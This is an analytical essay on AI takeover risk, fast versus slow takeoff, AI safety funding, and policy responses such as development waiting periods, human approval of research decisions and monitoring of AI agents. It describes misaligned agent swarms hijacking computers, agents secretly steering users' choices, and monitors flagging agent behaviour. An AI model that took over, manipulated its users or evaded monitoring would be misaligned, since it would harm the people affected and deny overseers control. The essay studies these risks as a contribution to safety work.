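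The problem is easiest to see with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, where many systems gradually weaken society. Vredenburgh compares this to banks that hold less and less cash. Each reduction looks harmless until a shock causes a crisis, so she recommends regular tests of how well the whole system would withstand a shock. But she points out that a sudden catastrophe can build up in the same way, if each slightly more advanced AI adds a little to the chance of a takeover.

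A regulator who judges systems one at a time is still more likely to notice a sudden danger than a slow one. One large jump in ability might exceed the 1% limit, while each of hundreds of small steps towards gradual disempowerment might stay below it. The regulator would then neglect the slower danger because it judged each step separately, even if that danger were just as permanent. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider enough decisions together, given how they have handled climate change.

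### Whether permanence favours sudden takeover

An AI-backed dictatorship or the gradual loss of human influence would last as long as a sudden AI takeover if it were truly permanent, so duration is no reason to give takeover priority over them. The weight each deserves depends on how likely it is to happen, how likely it is to be permanent, and how bad the result would be. Suppose a sudden takeover has a 5% chance of happening and a 90% chance of being permanent if it does, while gradual disempowerment has a 10% chance of happening and a 45% chance of being permanent if it does. Each then has a 4.5% chance of causing permanent harm, and they deserve equal weight if the results would be equally bad. The results might not be equally bad, since extinction seems worse than a comfortable life without political influence.

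Speed matters more for the chance to learn. In a slow decline, waiting for better evidence is often reasonable as long as people keep the means to act on it. With a fast takeoff, they would have to learn most of what they need beforehand. Option value therefore supports extra testing and being ready to pause before a dangerous step in AI development. For slower dangers, it supports keeping people in the jobs that give them leverage.

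Irreversibility gives people a reason to act on sudden AI takeover first if the dangerous step is close. But the same reason applies equally to a human coup that could happen just as quickly, so irreversibility alone can't determine which of the two should take priority.

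## Whether the problem is neglected and where extra effort does most

If five thousand people are working on the worst danger and ten on a lesser one, an extra researcher may do more good by joining the smaller group. So someone deciding where to work needs to know how much others will do in time about a sudden takeover and how much one more person could add, as well as how likely, permanent and harmful the takeover would be.

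### Why early work might count most in a fast takeoff

In their 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that the total amount of safety work depends on how fast takeoff is. In a slow takeoff, people would see the danger coming, and concern might spread as widely as it has for climate change. They could then do hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. That work would also be better directed, because researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, hardly anyone would have time to join, so work done in advance would make up most of the total. An extra year of research today therefore matters more if takeoff is fast.

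They thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing what to study, but said it would be a mistake to assume one when setting strategy, because strategy can change how fast takeoff is. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, and things go well in 50% of fast takeoffs and 80% of slow ones. Research that raises the 50% to 51% improves the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.2 percentage points. A policy that lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 19% improves it by 0.3 points, but someone who took a fast takeoff for granted would never consider that policy.

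Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, so it looks like a bad choice if takeoff will be fast. But if the AI couldn't understand itself either, it might be slower to improve itself. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so they thought people should perhaps prefer this kind of AI. They also worried that safety researchers who kept describing the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage someone to build an AI capable of it.

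### The comparison in numbers

Their argument has no formula, but it is easy to turn into one. Assume that each doubling of the total effort improves the chance of success by the same amount, so that going from 100 researchers to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. This assumption of *logarithmic returns* is reasonable when nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs. The value of one extra unit of work in a given scenario is then proportional to

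$$\frac{p \times t}{E},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the scenario, $t$ is its tractability (how much each doubling helps) and $E$ is the total effort that everyone makes in time to matter.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and gets 1,000 units of effort, while a slow one has an 80% chance and gets 100,000. The table shows how much an extra unit of effort would be worth in each case. Only the ratio between the values matters.

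| Assumption | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally tractable | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| Fast takeoff ten times less tractable | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| The same, and effort in the fast case five times larger | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

So two fairly ordinary changes are enough to reverse the conclusion.

Tractability is the harder of the two to judge. A commenter on the forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their advice depended on how hard alignment is. If alignment will almost certainly fail in a fast takeoff whatever anyone does, extra work on that case achieves very little, however few people are doing it. Someone replied that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is. They added that effort is probably best measured in doublings, which take much less work when the total is small. Suppose doubling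 the effort raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points in the fast case and 20 in the slow one. If doubling takes 1,000 units of work in the fast case and 100,000 in the slow one, each unit still adds ten times as much in the fast case. Allowing for the probability of each case reduces that ratio to the 2.5 in the table.

The last row assumes that effort in a slow takeoff would still total 100,000 units even though the field has grown. That makes sense if effort is limited by how many capable people society can spare. If today's growth also made the later effort five times larger, the ratio would stay at 2.5. But an extra unit would be worth only a fifth as much in both fast and slow takeoffs, so other problems would look better by comparison.

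The calculation also assumes that today's work is equally useful in both cases, which often isn't true. A way of monitoring current models might help in a takeoff next year but be obsolete by the end of one that lasts fifteen years. If only a tenth of the work remained useful in the slow case, the ratio in each row would be ten times higher. Training new researchers has the opposite effect, because in a slow takeoff they would have time to train others. If one unit of training grew into ten in the slow case but stayed at one in the fast case, each ratio would be ten times lower. Someone who develops monitoring methods and someone who trains researchers could therefore accept the same forecast and reasonably prepare for different takeoffs.

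### Early is not the same as fast

A similar argument is that effort matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but argues that they leave out a lot. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. *Leverage* here means how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

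With more time, people who want to reduce the risk can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the donors and staff in AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times larger after eight more years. If takeoff were also slower, donors might be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour for safety work while the AI was still under control.

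Forethought also asks how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Preventing one achieves much less if a dictator seizes power a month later. Two people each estimated the chance that a world without AI takeover would have a nearly ideal future. To get there, the world would have to avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, leave enough influence with people who have good values, and avoid settling moral questions too hastily. One person estimated a 21% chance if automation comes in 2027 and 27% if it comes in 2035, while the other estimated 4.4% and 6.8%.

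On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger cut. It doubts that donors can, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well with little time to start projects or train people. It tentatively advises people working on other problems, such as preventing coups, to plan for later dates, when an AI takeover is less likely to make their work irrelevant.

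The estimates are fragile. The two sets differ about fivefold, mainly because one gives a 57% chance in 2027 that enough people with good values would have influence, and the other gives 16%. Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 future look better. The exercise is more useful for showing that anyone comparing scenarios should ask what success would be worth in each.

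Only some of these considerations apply to a fast takeoff whenever it begins.

| Consideration | Does it apply to a late fast takeoff? |
|---|---|
| Governments and new researchers have little time to respond | Yes |
| Weaker, trusted AI has little time to help control stronger AI | Yes |
| One country or company can more easily gain a decisive lead | Yes |
| The field has had few years to gather money, staff and knowledge | No |
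| Safety researchers have close ties to the leading AI companies | Probably not |
| Chinese developers are less likely to be in the lead | No |

A fast takeoff in 2045 would follow nearly two more decades of preparation, so it might be much less neglected than a slow one that began next year. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is about how much work people can add once takeoff is under way, and it is strongest for a takeoff that is both early and fast.

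Forethought expects an early takeoff to be a fast one, because AI can probably automate software research, where the feedback loop is fastest, before it can automate chip design and manufacturing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that an early takeoff would probably be slower, because less unused computing power would have built up for AI to exploit. His argument depends on there being a large stock of chips that developers aren't yet using to full effect, and it was convenient for a company trying to build AGI soon. But if Altman were right, delaying AI could make takeoff faster, and people following Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to push for a slow takeoff would have to choose carefully which kind of delay to ask for.

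### What to do early and what to leave until later

In a 2014 essay on when people should work on existential risk, Ord described a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that they took the wrong approach, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

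But some work loses value if people put it off. It is better to discover early that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, and people who learn skills sooner can use them for longer. An hour spent bringing in new people might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be finished before other research can start, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building up the field, with more research on specific risks after that. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024. Researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. New recruits also have less time to contribute if takeoff might begin within a few years. By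 Ord's own reasoning, effort should have shifted from building the field towards research on specific risks.

After Ord wrote the essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out another reason to do some research early, which is that it is partly insurance against the danger coming sooner than expected. If that happens, less work will have been done, so each piece will count for more.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters for what each person does, but even more for how people divide the work. Some people in the field can prepare for a takeoff in 2027 while others train students for the 2030s, but one person would struggle to do both well.

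### How many people and how much money

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI in January 2023, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*). About three-quarters did technical research. By late 2025, organisations focused on AI safety employed roughly 1,100 people, not counting many academics who study the same problems. Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate of "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks from AGI, and compares this with the 3,000–4,000 employees of one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy.

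These figures are based on different definitions, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. None is limited to people working on loss of control, let alone those preparing for a fast takeoff. But the field is clearly much larger than in 2014, when it consisted of a few small groups.

Funding has grown even faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some grants may be counted twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to allocate $1 billion in 2026, more than half of that year's total.

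Some of the expected $1 billion in grants may not be funding researchers yet. In October, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026. Three large grants missing from the database bring the total to about $527 million, just over half of the expected amount. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for another $250 million of the expected amount, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Its programme also covers defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of that money would go towards preventing loss of control. However, these totals leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research.

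Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Even $200 billion would be more than a hundred times the $1.85 billion for safety. This ratio is a poor test of neglect, because a fire brigade doesn't need the same budget as the construction industry. A better test is how much the next million dollars would achieve. If returns are logarithmic, tripling safety funding cuts the value of an extra dollar to a third. The value falls less if the danger has also become more likely, as many researchers now think it has.

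Some other effects of AI receive far less from the same donors. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient for work on how AI might change health and the economies of poorer countries. The call offers $10–30 million, which is 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety. This doesn't show that present harms are more neglected overall, because courts, labour ministries and privacy regulators already work on them, and lists of AI safety funders don't include that effort.

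A fairer comparison is with other dangers that could be permanent, such as AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment. Forethought notes that these two have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years. Suppose twenty times as many people work on misaligned AI as on preventing coups, and coups are twenty times less likely but just as bad and as tractable. An extra person would then do equal good on either problem. The published totals don't include how many people work on each problem, so they can't show that a sudden AI takeover is the most neglected of the three.

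### From attention to useful work

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected public concern to produce a great deal of safety work in a slow takeoff. In 2026 the public is already concerned, before any takeoff. That concern could make a fast takeoff less neglected too, but only if someone provides the money, chooses a project and finds people able to do the research.

Giving the money away also takes staff. The funders in Manifund's list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including support staff. To distribute the expected $1.85 billion, each would have to handle about $13 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people working on AI resilience, who would each have to handle more than $80 million.

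Smaller projects still compete for very little money. One new fund with $1 million received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the fund supported only 33 projects. Another fund supports research on *corrigibility*, which means designing AI so that it lets people correct it or shut it down. This research bears directly on the problem of losing control, yet in its first round the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Other funders may have supported some of the projects these funds turned down, but the billion-dollar totals don't mean that everyone with a good idea can get funding.

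Donors can sometimes move quickly. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, according to its article *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant was to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient also has a team planning specifically for powerful AI to arrive soon. If other donors did the same, effort before a fast takeoff could grow several-fold, as in the last row of the earlier calculation.

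But the institute will need much longer than 12 days to hire people and produce useful results. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* uses this delay to argue for small grants now, even if much more money is coming. Large donors tend to support established organisations, so new ones need someone else to pay for their first year. The announcement also cites a prediction that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field becomes big enough in time. A new fund has an obvious interest in saying this, but the point about delay is sound because an organisation that opened a year too late might contribute nothing in a fast takeoff.

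### The tasks that still lack people

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began advertising for people to start AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* says there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and compares AI with industries that already have safety systems. Aviation has incident investigators and authorities that certify aircraft, and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient is offering from $200,000 for a first project to $200 million or more for a large organisation. A funder with that much to give wouldn't normally have to advertise for applicants, so good founders are probably scarcer than money, although the advertising could also mean that Coefficient is very selective about whom it supports.

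Plenty of people want to do the research. Training programmes expect more than 2,000 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, most of them early in their careers. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find. The field also lacks managers who can run a growing organisation, security specialists, and people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Experience takes years to gain, however much money is available, so these shortages are likely to last longest if takeoff comes soon.

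Research is also unevenly spread across subjects. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026. Around 650 were mainly about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and nine were mainly about control. Researchers publish a lot of control work elsewhere, so the real gap is smaller. The gap is still striking because people who fear a sudden takeover have reason to want more control research, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor.

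In 2014 almost anyone who joined the field made it noticeably larger, so it made sense to call the whole problem neglected. Today how much a new person adds depends much more on their skills. Another junior interpretability researcher joins hundreds of others, while an experienced security engineer might fill a post that has been empty for months. There are also still few plans for responding to a warning, and someone has to write them before a fast takeoff begins. If takeoff comes early enough that the problem is still badly neglected, it might be over before a graduate who needs three years of supervision finishes training.

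## What concentrating on fast takeoff would mean in practice

Some measures, such as a legal minimum time between generations of AI, would make a fast takeoff less likely or slow it down. Others, such as a rehearsed plan for disconnecting a data centre, would help people cope with a fast takeoff without changing its speed. Still others are worth having whether takeoff lasts six weeks or thirty years.

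The table sorts eight measures this way. Few people in the debate have commented on all eight, so the last column is partly inferred from what they have argued elsewhere.

| Measure | What it does | Who would support it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model may help build its successor | Slows takeoff | People who fear a sudden takeover, because it leaves time for tests |
| Verified US–China agreement to limit AI progress | Slows takeoff | People who fear a sudden takeover; perhaps also MacAskill and Moorhouse, because some bargains are possible only before anyone has won |
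| Rehearsed plans for disconnecting AI systems | Prepares for a fast takeoff | People who fear a sudden takeover; Narayanan and Kapoor might agree, because it adds resilience |
| Research on whether automated alignment work can be trusted | Prepares for a fast takeoff | Mainly people who fear a sudden takeover, because they may have to rely on it |
| List of AI research decisions that only people may make | Prepares, and helps at any speed | People who fear a sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment, because people keep some control |
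| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Helps at any speed | Nearly everyone, because outsiders learn what went wrong |
| Independent auditors inside AI companies | Helps at any speed | Nearly everyone, though they would want the auditors to look for different things |
| Limits on automating armies and police | Helps at any speed | People who fear coups or gradual disempowerment, and critics of AI surveillance |

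People agree most on the items in the lower rows. Someone who concentrated on fast takeoff would mostly be adding those in the upper rows, and the first two are the most controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, distrust restrictions that could leave powerful AI in a few hands.

### Preparing before the evidence is in

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one.

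Governments would first need a way to find out whether a fast takeoff is starting, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that a company uses for its own research or don't specify what the company must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that leading developers report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they decide to give internal systems more freedom. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a new system internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the US regulator does at nuclear power stations.

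To constrain an explosion, governments could limit how much AI's capabilities may rise in a given period. They could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also suggest war games, incident reports shared between countries, and tax incentives or prizes for safety research that the market neglects.

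Adapting to a fast takeoff would mean emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control. Officials might need AI tools to respond fast enough, along with safeguards to stop the government from misusing them.

All this has to start early because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, and legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. This is sensible under uncertainty because an unused plan is much less burdensome than a ban. But someone has to decide in advance what evidence would activate the measures, which is hard while Anthropic's staff and METR give such different figures for how much AI helps. The other two priorities depend on better information.

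### The decisions people still make

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) look more closely at what governments would need to know. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. By *handoff* they mean companies delegating AI research to AI agents, which covers doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next.

Companies have handed work to AI faster than they have handed over its review or direction. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Companies are now handing over review too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still choose the overall direction of research and approve the most important steps.

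A recent incident at OpenAI gives an idea of how fast people can react. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, someone began looking at it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. This is quick by human standards, but the agent could keep acting until then. A larger incident might also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and they kept to 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that companies could speed up in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could speed up enough.

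The crucial step would be to let AI approve actions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a new model inside the company, or weakening the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which of these decisions they reserve for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for some decisions but hasn't said which ones.

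Human approval achieves little if people accept whatever the AI recommends. In one trial, researchers secretly told participants' AI agents to favour a particular option, and participants chose it 86% of the time. Companies could test their managers by mixing deliberately bad proposals with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones the managers reject. US airport security runs a similar test by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

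Apollo already tests monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it stands to benefit from more testing. But these tests take few resources compared with the damage a mistake could do, and they would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, because a company could also lose track of what its agents were doing during a slow takeoff.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to it that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

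Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so extra time to study them would have taught researchers little about AI that could. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced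 chips, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the US.

On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block a model that fell short of the safety standards for its level of ability. The most direct limit on takeoff speed is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Safety research would be exempt, according to NTV's summary of the plan (2026).

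A waiting period would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, the length of one round of the loop. If companies learned to train a new model in two weeks, they could fit 26 generations into a year without a waiting period, about five with a 60-day wait, and three or four with a 90-day wait. With either wait, an explosion could continue only if each generation brought a much larger improvement.

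Even with this limit, older models could keep doing research while the newest one was on hold, and a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements that each fell below the threshold for a new model. Regulators would have to add them together, which is the difficulty Vredenburgh describes with judging AI systems one at a time.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. This ties the speed of progress to the state of safety work, whereas Amodei's waiting period depends mostly on how much time has passed. A fixed number of days is easier to enforce,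 but a limit based on monitoring is closer to what people need to know.

The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious plan. In July, its *AI 2040* set out a scenario in which the US and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the plan would involve a verified slowdown, radical transparency and spreading AI's benefits and power widely. The forum post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* compares it to an arms control treaty that still lets alignment research advance.

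Even under Plan A, people eventually hand some decisions over to AI. In a comment on the forum version, *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the plan's creators says that people should mostly hand over control once AI is competent and trustworthy enough, though he admits that building such AI may be very difficult. The ten years are meant to make the handover safer. Someone who thinks people should never hand over control would need a different plan, such as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed.

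### What companies and governments have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest in voluntarily slowing itself down. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may postpone it again if its safety work isn't ready. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining of Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks or More* (Mynavi News, Japan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period for models that advance the frontier. With three-month training runs, the wait lengthens each round by only about 15%, so its main value is in showing whether the rule can work.

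OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and has cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. It also followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to game them.

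Development hasn't stopped anywhere. The Bulgarian article *Fear of Losing Control* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models, including two from Anthropic in November. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) lists among the company's goals building an automated AI researcher and finding ways to keep people in the loop. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Elon Musk doubts research will slow but thinks companies might withhold what they develop from the public.

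Governments have been less receptive. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The US has since agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord with leading AI companies recommends outside evaluators.

Several bills in Congress would go further. Pistillo and colleagues describe two, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give officials emergency powers over dangerous AI. The bills' chances may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Oikonomikos Tachydromos, 2026). For now, the companies' promises to slow down are voluntary.

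### Who would hold the brake

Limits on AI research could concentrate power in those who escaped or enforced them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complaining that Amodei's plan would let established companies write rules that keep competitors out and doesn't address how to control the officials in charge. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favoured. A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks a government that believed superintelligence was near might take over the AI companies.

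Careful rules would reduce this danger. The same published limits could apply to every frontier developer, including government projects, and courts could review any order to stop. Amodei would let US states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A waiting period that applied only to models advancing the frontier would also slow the leader more than its followers, making it harder for one company to pull away. But these protections would fail under a government that ignored its courts, so people who support strong emergency powers because they fear an AI takeover should also take the risk of a human coup seriously.

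Fear of a rival's takeoff could be dangerous even before any takeoff began. A government that believed another country was months from a decisive lead might race to get there first or attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence in which a state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would have to expect sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres.

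Deterrence of this kind might slow a race, but it would be fragile in a fast takeoff. A rival would have to recognise the start of an intelligence explosion, which even METR's staff inside Anthropic couldn't confirm, and might have only weeks to decide. It could attack because of a false alarm or wait until an attack would no longer work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would respond, and fund ways to check what others are doing. Such checks are useful because a country that can see its rival hasn't started a takeoff has less reason to strike.

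Competition with China limits how long the US could slow down. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of such a lead. The US could delay once or twice, but not indefinitely, unless China also slowed down or chip restrictions held it back. Those restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate, which could hinder an agreement that would make a slowdown last.

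### If the forecasts are wrong

Public warnings about a takeoff in 2027 could make people less willing to listen later if nothing happens. This would be partly unfair, because someone who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe expects it not to happen. But people tend to remember the warning without the probability. If Amodei is right about 2023, a pause that year might also have used up political support before researchers could do much with the time.

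People who fear a fast takeoff can protect themselves by tying their proposals to conditions instead of dates. A law that applied once AI could do research without human help would look no worse if that didn't happen until 2035. They could also say in advance what would make them less worried, such as several years of heavy automation without faster progress. This wouldn't prevent all the damage, because a policy without a date attracts less attention, but their proposals would still be defensible if 2027 turned out to be uneventful.

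Plans tailored closely to a fast takeoff might also be useless in a slow one. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wished that Plan A had spent more time on what to do if recursive self-improvement stalled, since competition could still lead to gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power. Limits on AI progress could even do net harm in that case, by delaying medical advances to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened.

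Many preparations for a fast takeoff would also help if takeoff were slow. Auditors who learned in 2027 how a company's research works would still be useful in 2037. Some preparations would go to waste, such as drills based on a particular generation of data centres, but people don't usually regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. It matters that the drills are cheap and that expensive limits take effect only when there is evidence for them.

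### Dividing a budget

A funder who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be can divide money among work that helps only in a fast takeoff, work that helps only in a slow one, and general work that helps in both. Suppose that both outcomes matter equally, that nobody else is spending anything, and that each doubling of spending is equally useful wherever the work applies, as in the earlier leverage calculation. The best share for each type of work is then proportional to the chance that it will help.

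| Chance of a fast takeoff | Work for a fast takeoff only | General work | Work for a slow takeoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

General work gets half the money in every row because it is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow. The funder could therefore commit half the budget to work such as auditing and incident reporting without first settling how fast takeoff will be. That share would fall if general work were less effective. For example, if it were half as useful as specialised work, the middle row would become roughly 17%, 33% and 50%.

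The funder should also account for what others spend. Suppose it has $100 million and thinks a fast takeoff has a 25% chance, while others are already spending $10 million on preparing for a fast takeoff, $60 million on general work and $30 million on preparing for a slow one. To bring the combined $200 million into line with the table, the funder should add $15 million for fast takeoff, $40 million for general work and $45 million for slow takeoff.

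Many forecasters expect a fast takeoff to come soon if it comes at all, so money for it does little good unless the funder spends it in the next few years. Money for a slow takeoff can mostly wait until people know more. A funder with $100 million to spend over ten years who follows the middle row might spend all $12.5 million for a fast takeoff in the first three years, spread the general money evenly over the ten, and hold back nine-tenths of the money for a slow takeoff until after the third year. Work that helps only in a fast takeoff would then receive 40% of the spending in those three years, even though the funder thinks a slow one is three times as likely.
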